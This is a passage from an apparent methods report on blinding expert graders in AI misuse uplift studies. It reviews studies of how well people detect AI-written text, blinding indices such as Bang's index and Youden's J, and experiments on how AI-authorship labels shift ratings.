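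The cues can also be weaker than in this example. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) combined many linguistic features to distinguish LLM-modified scientific texts from the human originals. In random pairs of one modified and one original text, its statistical model scored the modified text higher 65% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, that corresponds to a d of about 0.54, or 61% correct guesses about single texts.

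## How well can experts tell AI-assisted work from unassisted work?

When people guess whether a person or a model wrote a text, their accuracy ranges from worse than chance to almost perfect. Knowing the subject seems to help little, but regularly writing with language models can help a great deal, and so can an obvious difference between the two kinds of text. In most of the experiments below, readers chose between two answers, so random guesses would be right half the time.

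### Why two well-known experiments disagree

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) is often cited as evidence that people cannot recognize AI writing. The researchers showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real users and others from GPT-3-generation language models. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each guess whether they were right helped much.

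Participants agreed with one another slightly more than random guessers would, because they shared some mistaken rules of thumb. For example, they were more suspicious of profiles with grammatical errors, although a model was less likely to have written those profiles. They also trusted profiles that mentioned family, which is not a sign of a human author. The profiles did contain some usable evidence, since a rule that flagged any profile other readers had marked as repetitive or nonsensical was right 58.8% of the time.

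Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, reached a very different result with nine freelancers. In the first experiment, each freelancer read 30 articles from American publications and 30 that GPT-4o had written under the same titles, all under 1,000 words. The four who did not use language models for writing suspected AI in 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones. The five who often used them for writing suspected AI in 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. These five then read 240 more articles, including some by other models, and were never told which of their guesses were right. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

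Both groups read the same first 60 articles, so neither article length nor the choice of model can explain the gap between them. Experience is the most likely explanation, although nine people are a small sample. Like Jakesch's participants, the inexperienced readers mistook grammatical errors for a sign of AI writing. The experienced readers knew that people make more of these errors than models do, and they looked instead for overused words such as "testament", formulaic sentences and quotations that all sounded alike.

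Feedback did not help the participants who received it in Jakesch and colleagues' study, possibly because they were judging short professional profiles. Short texts leave little room for a model's habits to show, so there may have been little to learn. But neither experiment varied length, and long texts can also be hard to judge. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews recent studies and lists an experiment by Jain in which 20 experienced surgeons judged manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time.

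Even experienced readers can fail badly with an unfamiliar model. One of the five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study recognized 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, mainly because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When the researchers had o1-pro avoid the known giveaways, the same reader recognized none of its articles. The five readers' majority vote masked these failures, but a misuse study with one or two graders per plan can't rely on such a vote.

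### Newer models and partly AI-written text

Most recent experiments have found accuracy near chance. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, and counted only two of the 24 results on text as clearly better than chance. That count is too low, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. In a study by Goodman and colleagues, two raters recognized AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but Ramos's method can never count a result from two readers as clearly better than chance.

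The general public still does poorly at telling AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated how likely each news text was to be machine-written, and they gave practically the same ratings to texts by humans as to texts by six language models.

Specialists can struggle to recognize AI writing even in their own field. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists 60 abstracts describing 15 published studies. Each study had its original abstract and one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists suspected AI in 49% of the AI abstracts and 38% of the human ones. They answered "Unsure" in only 14 of 480 cases, but those who felt confident were no more accurate. They also hardly agreed on which abstracts were AI-written. They judged Claude's abstracts to be human 60% of the time, almost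 as often as the originals.

These urologists could compare many texts of the same kind, which should have made sorting easier. However, the AI abstracts came from three models, and the researchers had given every abstract the same section headings. The human abstracts were also published work, probably more polished than a plan a student writes in an afternoon.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) shows that an individual can do far better on academic prose. An informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, some written by people and some by Claude, and identified 108 correctly (90%). The other 12 judgments were wrong guesses, six on human texts and six on AI texts, although the reader could have answered "cannot decide". The study had only one reader, so we can't tell how unusual this ability is.

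An uplift grader also has to recognize text that is partly AI-written, which is probably harder. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) created five versions of each of 30 article introductions. One was entirely human, one was written by GPT-4o from a title alone, and the other three were lightly edited by GPT-4o, heavily edited by it, or written by it from a person's notes. Five specialists identified the correct version 19% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They suspected some AI help in 25 of the 30 entirely human introductions, but in only 20 of the 30 that GPT-4o wrote from a title alone.

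Readers who know the technology can also fail to recognize AI writing. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 33 readers with training in machine learning or a related field whether an abstract was human-written, AI-edited or AI-written. All of them had used language models, but they were right for only 35 of 98 abstracts (36%, against 33% by chance). They suspected AI involvement in 53% of the abstracts that had it and 56% of those that did not. The AI text came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may not hold for the models in current uplift studies. It does suggest that using a chatbot, or understanding how one works, is not the same preparation as the daily writing and editing that Russell and colleagues' best readers did.

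Two further experiments used text from people who had a chatbot available while they wrote. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picked the text that seemed more human, and their choices did not depend on how much of it the writer had copied from the chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were fairly successful at finding AI-written answers among those of real survey participants. The paper attributes this mostly to participants making no effort to hide their AI use, and predicts that the raters' advantage will be temporary. People in the LLM arm of an uplift study are allowed to use the model, so they also have little reason to disguise its text.

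### Experts who were scoring the work

A few medical studies resemble uplift studies more closely, because the people guessing the source were also grading the work. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses for 76 emergency-room patients. Two physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and guessed whether each came from a person or an AI, or answered "can't tell". One guessed correctly 15.2% of the time and answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time. For the other, the figures were 3.1% and 94.4%. The researchers concluded that the blinding had worked.

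The percentages are low mostly because the physicians were reluctant to guess. If they are shares of all the lists, the first physician was wrong about only 1.2% of lists and right in about 93% of the cases where they named a source, compared with about 55% for the second. The first physician therefore seems to have recognized roughly one list in seven. A grader who answers "can't tell" may still have a weak suspicion that could affect a score.

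The two physicians had almost no prose to judge. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes how the researchers extracted the names of the diagnoses, had a language model spell out abbreviations, and cut each list to five entries. That removed nearly every style cue, so the result is weak evidence about graders who read several pages of a participant's writing.

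In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists read 62 full written discussions of difficult cases, half by expert physicians and half by an AI system called CaBot, and judged the source of each. They were right about 16 (26%), with one "unsure" answer counted as wrong. One internist found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's.

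A score so far below 50% suggests that the internists could tell the two kinds of text apart but mislabeled them. They also rated CaBot's discussions more highly, so perhaps they assumed that the better argument came from a person. Consistently wrong guesses would still be a problem in an uplift study, because graders would suspect AI use more often in the control arm than in the LLM arm, and the effect of those beliefs on scores would not cancel out between the arms.

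Experts do best when AI-assisted work differs obviously from unassisted work. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators recognized nearly all of a chatbot's answers to questions about drug treatment. The chatbot's median answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians. Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* also did well, though they misidentified 30% of the AI answers and only 4% of the human ones.

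Some high scores partly reflect a sample made up mostly of AI writing. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three liver surgeons judged whether short articles were written by AI or by trainee surgeons. The articles came from ten AI tools and four trainees. The surgeons were right 79% of the time, but answering "AI" every time would have scored 71%.

In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, experts graded medical-school essay answers written by students and by Microsoft Copilot. They identified the source correctly just over half the time, although one grader classified every answer correctly. In *Can artificial intelligence generate scientific discussion that passes peer review for publication*, researchers submitted an orthopaedic manuscript whose discussion and conclusion came from a model. None of the six peer reviewers identified the AI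 text, and five recommended publication after revisions.

| Study | Readers and texts | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack and colleagues | 8 urologists; abstracts | 50% | 53%, without "Unsure" |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 specialists; introductions with five degrees of AI help | 20% | 19% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2 physicians; lists of diagnoses | 50% if they guessed | 15.2% and 3.1%; mostly "can't tell" |
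| *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* | 5 internists; case discussions | 50% | 26% |
| *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* | Expert graders; essay answers | 50% | 53% |
| *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* | 3 liver surgeons; short reviews | 50% (71% by always answering "AI") | 79% |
| *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* | Readers of answers to retina questions | 50% | 83% |
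| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | 3 evaluators; drug advice | 50% | 99–100% of the chatbot's answers |

### Graders in a misuse uplift study

No published misuse uplift study appears to report how accurately its graders could tell which arm a piece of work came from. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes its trial as investigator-blinded, but its main outcome was whether participants completed laboratory work, so recognizing AI prose mattered less. Any estimate of this accuracy for graders of written plans has to come from the experiments above.

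In the compost study, graders' ability to tell the arms apart could vary widely. Suppose that half of the 60 people in the LLM arm hand in text written by the model and the other half write just like the control arm. Graders as good as the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' first experiment would suspect AI in about 29 of the 60 LLM-arm plans and 2 of the 60 control plans. If they guessed each plan's arm on that basis, they would be right for 72% of all plans. Graders as good as Hack and colleagues' urologists would suspect AI in about 26 LLM-arm plans and 23 control plans, and would be right for 53%.

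Real graders could fall anywhere in this range, or outside it. Their knowledge of biology or chemistry probably won't help them much, as the results for urologists and surgeons suggest. They are also focused on the content of the plans, and a technical plan has fewer of the invented quotations and flowery endings that give away an AI news article. Because graders get no feedback, one with a mistaken rule of thumb may keep applying it to every plan. But the lack of feedback would do little to stop a grader who writes with chatbots every day from recognizing AI text, since Russell and colleagues' readers had no feedback either.

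Other features of uplift studies make guessing easier. Graders often know that the study is about AI, which may help them. In an experiment by Kober and colleagues that Ramos reviewed, women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning, but the experiment had only 21 participants. Control plans by hurried novices may also look much less like AI writing than published abstracts do, and long plans give graders more chances to notice a model's habits.

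A grader who cannot recognize AI writing could also ask a chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on 860 documents. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified all of the human-written prose and 96.5% of the fully AI-written texts. When a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, Claude recognized the AI prose in 81% of cases, far better than Cheng and colleagues' specialists did on mixed text. Claude also recognized AI ideas in 98% of the texts that people had written in their own words from a model's suggestions. A study that relies on blind graders therefore needs to forbid them from putting participants' work into a chatbot, even for help with scoring.

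## How can a study test whether its graders guessed the arm?

The simplest test is to ask the graders. Some medical researchers ask patients, clinicians or outcome assessors which treatment they think each patient received, usually with "don't know" as a third answer. An uplift study could similarly ask its graders which arm they think each plan came from. Each answer is called an arm guess.

Few medical trials report testing whether their blinding worked. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (Kolahi, Bang and Park, 2009) cites two reviews in which 31 of 1,599 trials (2%) and 15 of 191 trials (8%) gave evidence of whether blinding had worked. Most of the tests in the larger review covered only the participants.

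### Turning guesses into a number

Suppose the graders in the compost study make one guess about each of the 120 plans, with these results:

| Arm | Guessed "LLM" | Guessed "control" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM (60 plans) | 36 | 12 | 12 | (36 − 12)/60 = 0.40 |
| Control (60 plans) | 18 | 30 | 12 | (30 − 18)/60 = 0.20 |

The last column is a blinding index, a number computed from arm guesses that shows how far they depart from chance. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed this one, which is calculated separately for each arm:

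Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every guess in the arm is correct and −1 if every guess is wrong. It is 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, or if everyone answers "don't know". The 0.40 in the LLM arm means correct guesses outnumber wrong ones by 40% of the plans in that arm.

Youden's J summarizes the guesses from both arms in one number. It is the share of LLM-arm texts that graders believe were AI-assisted minus the same share for control texts. If each "don't know" counts as half a guess for each arm, graders suspect AI in (36 + 6)/60 = 70% of the LLM-arm plans and (18 + 6)/60 = 40% of the control plans. J is therefore 0.30, which is also the average of the two Bang indices. When the arms are the same size, the share of correct guesses is (1 + J)/2, or 65% here.

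J can be negative. For example, the internists who identified the source of only about 16 of 62 case discussions would have a J of about −0.48.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* that blinding has worked if people hold the same beliefs about both arms, even if 90% of them believe they are looking at the treatment. Their index is the difference between the arms in the share of people who guess "treatment", so it equals J when "don't know" answers are split equally.

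In one close medical parallel to an uplift study, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made an initial interpretation. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) reproduce the trial's data in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. For the AI's interpretations, 557 guesses were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know". For the sonographers', the counts were 573, 418 and 764. Bang's indices are 0.07 and 0.09, and J is about 0.08, equivalent to 54% correct. The trial shows that experts can make thousands of such guesses in the course of their work.

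### What "don't know" means

A "don't know" answer can mean real ignorance or reluctance to commit. In a trial by Petroff and colleagues, 8 of 28 patients (29%) gave this answer at one site and 52 of 72 (72%) at another. They suspect the difference came from how staff asked the question, and they recommend dropping the option. People who have no idea would then pick an arm at random, although some might leave the question blank.

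Another solution is to let people say "don't know" and then press them for a guess. Researchers did this in a trial of a cholesterol drug, and asked the other participants how strongly they held their belief. From the counts that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give, J works out at 0.33 among the 61 people who strongly believed they knew their treatment, 0.24 among those who somewhat believed it, and 0.03 among those who had first answered "don't know". Counting "don't know" as half a guess for each arm was therefore about right in that trial. It may not be right for graders in every study, so it is worth pressing them too.

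### James's index and what it can hide

An older measure, from *An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial* (1996), is known as James's index. It combines both arms in one number from 0 to 1:

James's index = [1 + P_D + (1 − P_D) × K] / 2, where K = (P_O − P_E) / P_E

P_D is the share of all answers that are "don't know". P_O is a weighted share of the definite guesses, in which a correct guess counts as 0 and a wrong guess counts as 0.5. P_E is the value P_O would have if the guesses were unrelated to the arm. A "don't know" has a weight of 1, which enters the formula through P_D.

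In the compost study, P_D is 24/120 = 0.20. Of the 96 definite guesses, 30 are wrong, so P_O is 0.5 × 30/96 = 0.156. Random guessing would get half of them wrong, so P_E is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and K is (0.156 − 0.25)/0.25 = −0.375. The index is (1 + 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.375)/2 = 0.45.

A value of 0 means that every guess was correct, and random guessing produces 0.5 when nobody answers "don't know". By the usual rule, researchers conclude that blinding failed only if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.5. Here the 95% interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.54 even if all 120 guesses were independent, so researchers following this rule would not conclude that blinding failed.

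When both arms have the same number of definite guesses, James's index simplifies to (1 + P_D − J)/2, so "don't know" answers raise it whatever the other guesses are. Petroff and colleagues give an extreme example in which each arm has 100 people, 85 of whom answer "don't know" while the other 15 all guess correctly. James's index is 0.85, which looks like excellent blinding. One physician in the emergency-room study by Brodeur and colleagues showed a similar pattern, answering "can't tell" for most lists and rarely being wrong about the rest.

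James's index can also hide opposite patterns in the two arms. Suppose the graders suspect AI in most plans from each arm. The LLM arm still has 36 correct guesses, 12 wrong and 12 "don't know", but the control arm now has 12 correct, 36 wrong and 12 "don't know". Bang's indices are 0.40 and −0.40, and James's index is 0.60. James's index would also be 0.60 if each arm had 24 correct guesses, 24 wrong and 12 "don't know".

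This happened in a trial of electrical stimulation, *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*. James's index for the participants was 0.47, and the researchers classed them as blinded. Their Bang indices were 0.46 in the active arm and −0.44 in the sham arm, because participants in both tended to think they had received the real treatment. The assessor could tell the arms apart, with Bang indices of 0.48 and 0.46.

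J does not distinguish universal suspicion from even guessing either, since it is 0 in both cases. This matters less, because equally common suspicion in both arms cancels out of the uplift if it changes scores equally in each. Bang's index for one arm alone can overstate how well people tell the arms apart. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues re-analyze, all 42 patients in the active arm guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients in the sham arm also believed they had received real acupuncture, so J was only about 0.10.

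J is the most useful single number for an uplift study because researchers can use it to estimate the error in the scores. The study should also report the counts for each arm, since readers can calculate any of the indices from them. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues mention rough cutoffs of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction for Bang's index, but advise readers to rely on the estimate and its confidence interval instead.

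### A few graders, many guesses

If the 120 compost guesses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for J would be about 0.15 to 0.45, or 58% to 72% correct. But a misuse study usually has only a few graders, each judging many plans. Since graders can differ widely in skill, thirty guesses by one person reveal much less about graders in general than one guess each by thirty people. *CONSORT 2010* (Moher, 2010) calls it a serious error to treat several observations from one participant as independent, and the same reasoning applies to graders.

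Suppose four graders each read 15 plans from each arm, and their values of J are 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.00. The average is still 0.30. Treating each grader as a single observation gives a standard deviation of 0.32 and a standard error of 0.32/√4 = 0.16. Because there are only four observations, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from about −0.20 to 0.80.

The wide interval applies to claims about how well experts in general recognize AI-assisted plans. The bias in this study's scores depends on what these four graders believed about these plans, and their J of 0.30 is direct evidence of that. The individual values also show that the first grader's scores are most at risk.

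### When good work gives the arm away

A J of 0.30 could reflect the quality of the plans rather than style cues. Graders who expect a language model to help may guess "LLM" whenever a plan is good, and if the model does help, many of those guesses will be correct.

David Sackett, a clinical epidemiologist, made this objection to blinding tests in medicine. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) retell his example in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*. In a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, the clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they tended to believe that patients who did well had taken it, but aspirin was more effective. The clinicians' guesses reflected the patients' results and their own expectations, so the test could not show whether anyone had discovered which drug a patient was taking. Sackett called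 such testing a "mug's game". The statistician Stephen Senn went further, arguing that a successful trial *should* have "unblinding through efficacy".

A recent fertility trial shows how strongly results can influence guesses. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) asked women to guess whether they had received a procedure on the lining of the womb or a sham version. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy, but among the women asked at the end, those who had become pregnant were more likely to guess that they had received the real one. All 9 who became pregnant after the real procedure guessed this, as did 5 of the 8 who became pregnant after the sham. Among those who had not become pregnant, 29 of 57 in the real group and 15 of 62 in the sham group guessed that they had received the real procedure.

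Differences in quality can produce a positive J even if the plans contain no style cues. Suppose the model raises scores by 1 point and scores in each arm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A grader who guesses "LLM" for every plan that scores above the midpoint between the arms' averages would be right Φ(0.25) = 60% of the time, giving a J of 0.20. Getting a J of 0.30 from quality alone would take an uplift of about 1.5 points. In the compost study, then, quality could account for much of J but probably not all of it.

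This ambiguity is the main reason medical journals stopped asking for blinding tests. The 2001 version of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that hundreds of journals support, asked researchers to report how they had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, explain that they removed this request because no empirical evidence supported the practice and they doubted whether any such assessment was valid. Moher adds that participants and clinicians usually know how the patient fared, so their answers may be accurate guesses about whether the treatment worked.

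The 2025 revision did not restore the item. EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, which explains the current rule, repeats the objection about patients' outcomes but encourages anyone who does test blinding to report the findings in full, with their limitations. It also asks researchers to report the risk of unblinding, which only 8% of 300 trial publications did. It suggests that checks before a trial begins can help reduce that risk.

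Webster and colleagues think CONSORT gave up on such tests too easily. They argue that clinicians' hunches can bias the comparison, even when wrong, if they are more common in one arm, but not if they are equally common in both, so a test is informative either way. The argument applies well to uplift studies. A horticulturist who suspects AI because a plan is unusually good may still take off 0.3 points for the suspected AI use, and since the LLM arm has more good plans, the measured uplift would shrink. However, a grader who settles on a score first and then guesses the arm from it does not bias the comparison, and J would be the same in both cases.

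### Separating style from quality

Asking graders why they made each guess, as Webster and colleagues recommend, can reduce the ambiguity. In Lensen and colleagues' trial, 83 women correctly guessed that they had received the real procedure and gave a reason. Of these, 53 mentioned pain and only 7 mentioned pregnancy. Pain comes from the procedure, so these answers suggest a real loss of blinding. In the compost study, "bold headings and no spelling mistakes" would suggest that the grader guessed from style, while "knew to mix the pots along the windowsill" would suggest a guess based on quality. Someone who does not know the arms should sort the reasons. However, people are not always right about what influenced them, and patients in Petroff and colleagues' trial sometimes described mere guesses as solid information.

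Graders' guesses can also be compared among plans with similar scores. If they rely only on quality, they should suspect AI equally often in LLM-arm and control plans that received the same score. Here is one way the compost results might break down, again with each "don't know" as half a guess:

| Score | LLM-arm plans guessed "LLM" | Control plans guessed "LLM" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 0.25 |
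| 5–6 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0.25 |
| 7–10 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 0.17 |

Graders suspect AI more often in better plans, as Sackett would expect. But they also suspect it more often in the LLM arm within every score band, so something other than the score is helping them guess the arm. Weighted by the number of plans in each band, the average difference between arms is 0.225, three quarters of the original J.

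This comparison is less reliable if graders take points off plans they suspect came from the AI arm, because a suspected plan that scores 5 is then better than an unsuspected plan with the same score. Matching on a second grader's scores helps only partly, since that grader may have noticed the same cues. It would be safer to match plans on rubric items that leave little room for opinion, such as whether the plan uses equal-sized pots.

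The most direct check is to mask the technical content of the texts and ask separate readers to guess which arm each text came from. An assistant could replace every object, action and quantity with a neutral word. A sentence from the polished compost plan would become "ACTION the OBJECTS daily to provide BENEFIT, and give each one AMOUNT of SUBSTANCE every other day", while the hurried version would read "ACTION them every day so they get BENEFIT, AMOUNT SUBSTANCE each every other day". Readers who can still tell the arms apart must be relying mainly on presentation. In a misuse study, masking also removes the hazardous details, so a wider range of people can take part.

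Masking is imperfect because a more complete plan is usually longer, even with its nouns removed. Showing readers passages of equal length would reduce this problem but also remove length as a style cue. The readers also need about as much experience with chatbots as the graders. They will be looking for signs of AI, while the graders were focused on judging plans. The readers' J therefore indicates how much the style could reveal, and the graders may have noticed less.

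Medical researchers have used outside observers in similar ways. Kolahi and colleagues describe panels of volunteers who try to tell a drug from its placebo before a trial begins, and Webster and colleagues describe professionals who watch videos of procedures and guess which treatment the patient received. An uplift team could ask readers to sort a few pilot plans by arm, and change the submission form if they do so easily.

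### Before or after scoring

Medical researchers disagree about when to ask patients which arm they think they were in, partly because patients' results can influence their guesses. Petroff and colleagues want researchers to ask soon after treatment, before patients can feel whether it is working. Others prefer the end of the trial, because blinding can fail at any point. In Lensen and colleagues' study, timing made little difference overall. Of the 113 women who guessed both early and late, 85 (75%) gave the same answer each time.

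Graders see a plan's style and quality together, so a study can't ask them to guess the arm before they have seen the quality. The main danger with graders is that asking them to guess makes them suspicious. A grader who has to guess the arm before scoring will look for signs of AI, and the resulting belief may change the score. Asking after each score protects only the first plan, because the grader then expects the question.

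It is therefore safest to ask after all the scores are final. The graders can then reread the plans in a new random order, without seeing their earlier scores, and guess the arm for each. But they will now be searching for cues they might have overlooked while scoring, so J may come out too high. Rereading also takes time, but graders could reread only a random sample from each arm. A large study could ask a random half of its graders after every plan and the other half only at the end. If the two halves' scores differ, asking the question has probably influenced the grading.

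A study could ask graders both "Which arm was this participant in?" and "Did AI help to write this?" The answers can differ because some people in the LLM arm never use the model. A blinding index strictly requires the first question, but the second is closer to the belief that might change a score. The study should also ask for each grader's confidence and reasons, and tell all graders the same thing about how many plans came from each arm. Nobody should learn which guesses were right until all the guesses are in.

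Researchers should choose their main blinding index before they see any guesses, and publish the counts of guesses for each arm and each grader. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues found that researchers who run medical trials often leave out the figures needed to calculate an index and cannot supply them on request.

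## Do graders mark work up or down when they think AI helped?

In most experiments, people who believe that AI helped with a piece of work score it slightly lower or about the same. The penalty is best documented for creative writing. Two large experiments with software engineers, whose task is closer to an uplift grader's, found no significant effect on ratings of the code itself. No published experiment appears to have tested experts grading plans for a misuse study, so even the direction of the belief effect δ is uncertain for those graders.

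### The same text with different labels

A study cannot measure δ by comparing the plans its graders suspect with the rest, because the plans themselves differ. Quality also influences suspicion. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who like a work tend to think a human made it, so suspected texts would score lower even if suspicion had no effect on grading. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their data. Their readers found abstracts clear when they believed AI had written them, but they may have guessed AI because the abstracts were clear.

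To solve this, researchers randomize the belief by showing the same text to some readers with a human label, to others with an AI label and to others with no label. Since the text is the same, its content and style can't explain a difference in average scores. Suppose one compost plan averages 5.6 with the label "written with AI", 5.9 with "written without AI" and 5.8 with no label. If graders believe the labels, δ is 5.6 − 5.9 = −0.3. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered the score by 0.2 and the human label raised it by 0.1.

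### The human-authorship halo

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how authorship labels affect judgments of literary style. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version for 30 of them. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage was by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and participants chose the passage that better matched the style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

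The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. They labeled the passages "A" and "B" in the blind condition and used the true authors' names in the open-label condition. In the third condition, they swapped the names, so GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name.

| Condition | People choosing GPT-4's passage | AI judges choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 49.4% |
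| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Reversed minus correct | 13.7 points (h = 0.28) | 34.3 points (h = 0.70) |

The effect was small for people and fairly large for the AI judges, as measured by Cohen's h, the counterpart of Cohen's d for percentages. All 13 models were more biased than the people were on average. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and reversing the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points (h = 0.52). These results suggest that automated graders, such as the one OpenAI used to check its experts' scores, could have the same bias.

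The result from human judges probably overstates how much a grader's scores would change if they believed AI had helped. Swapping the labels changed how both passages were labeled at once, while a grader scores one plan at a time. The label marking a passage as human-written also named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin found the same bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on AI judges.

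### Advice, translations and code

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice from humans and from a language model, and either kind could be labeled as human or AI. The model's advice scored 0.53 standard deviations higher, but an AI label lowered scores by 0.26. If graders behaved like this and always recognized AI help, their scores would understate the model's advantage by about half.

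In *Human or machine?* (Cao and Zhou, 2026), 60 master's students in translation scored two translations from 1 to 5 on fidelity, fluency and completeness. Half of the students saw true human or AI labels, and half saw reversed ones. Translations averaged 12.35 out of 15 when labeled as AI and 13.67 when labeled as human (d = 0.65). The gap is 11% of the range from 3 to 15, slightly above the 10% threshold for material uplift in Amazon's study. However, the experiment used only two texts.

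Academic evaluators may have a similar bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators of German theses favored texts labeled as human-written over identical texts labeled as AI-written. In the paper's own experiment, expert reviewers saw no labels, and their decisions did not depend on whether an abstract was originally written by AI or a human.

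The results for software engineers are different. Dataconomy's *fear of judgment deters women from ai tools* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. When they believed the author had used AI, they rated the author's competence 0.31 standard deviations lower but did not rate the work significantly differently. Uplift graders should therefore score the plan and not the writer's skill. Amazon's separate expertise scale left room for graders to judge the writer.

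In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A sentence beside the code stated whether its author had used AI, but this had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The same engineers rated code higher when its author had a senior job title, so their ratings could be influenced. Almost all of them (97.8%) used AI to write code, which may explain why disclosing AI use had no detectable effect. In the earlier experiment, the competence penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI (d = −0.46, compared with −0.02 among those who had). But Butler and colleagues did not check whether every engineer noticed the sentence, and the effect on those who did could be larger than the average.

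| Experiment | Raters and work | Effect of an AI label, compared with a human label |
|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | 556 people; literary style | h = −0.28 |
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* | 500 people; advice | d = −0.26 |
| Cao and Zhou | 60 translation students; translations | d = −0.65 |
| Dataconomy | 1,026 engineers; code | Work: not significant. Author's competence: d = −0.31 |
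| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers; code | Work: not significant. Author's competence: d = −0.07, not significant |

Experiments have not always found a penalty, even for creative writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans at first found no meaningful effect of disclosing AI use (*Art-ificial Intelligence*, 2023). Their later paper, whose abstract appears in *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026), reports a consistent penalty across 16 experiments with 27,491 people. The penalty averaged 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect on ratings of short fiction, but with about 250 readers it could easily have missed a small one.

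An average can also hide opposite effects on good and bad work. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people short science texts and found that an AI label made correct information seem less credible and incorrect information more credible. If graders reacted this way, they would score good plans lower and bad plans higher when they suspected AI help, and no single δ would describe both effects.

### Why suspicion could lower or raise a score

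Distrust is the simplest reason for a lower score. A grader who knows that chatbots invent facts may give no credit for an unfamiliar claim that they would accept from a person. They may also read more closely and find more real errors. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' discussions, concludes that skepticism toward AI code leads to deeper review. The students in Cao and Zhou's study also edited a translation more heavily when they believed it came from AI.

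Some graders may also feel that the participant did not earn the points, which can be a fair objection in a classroom. The grading instructions can explain that a workable plan for causing harm is just as dangerous if a chatbot supplied the ideas.

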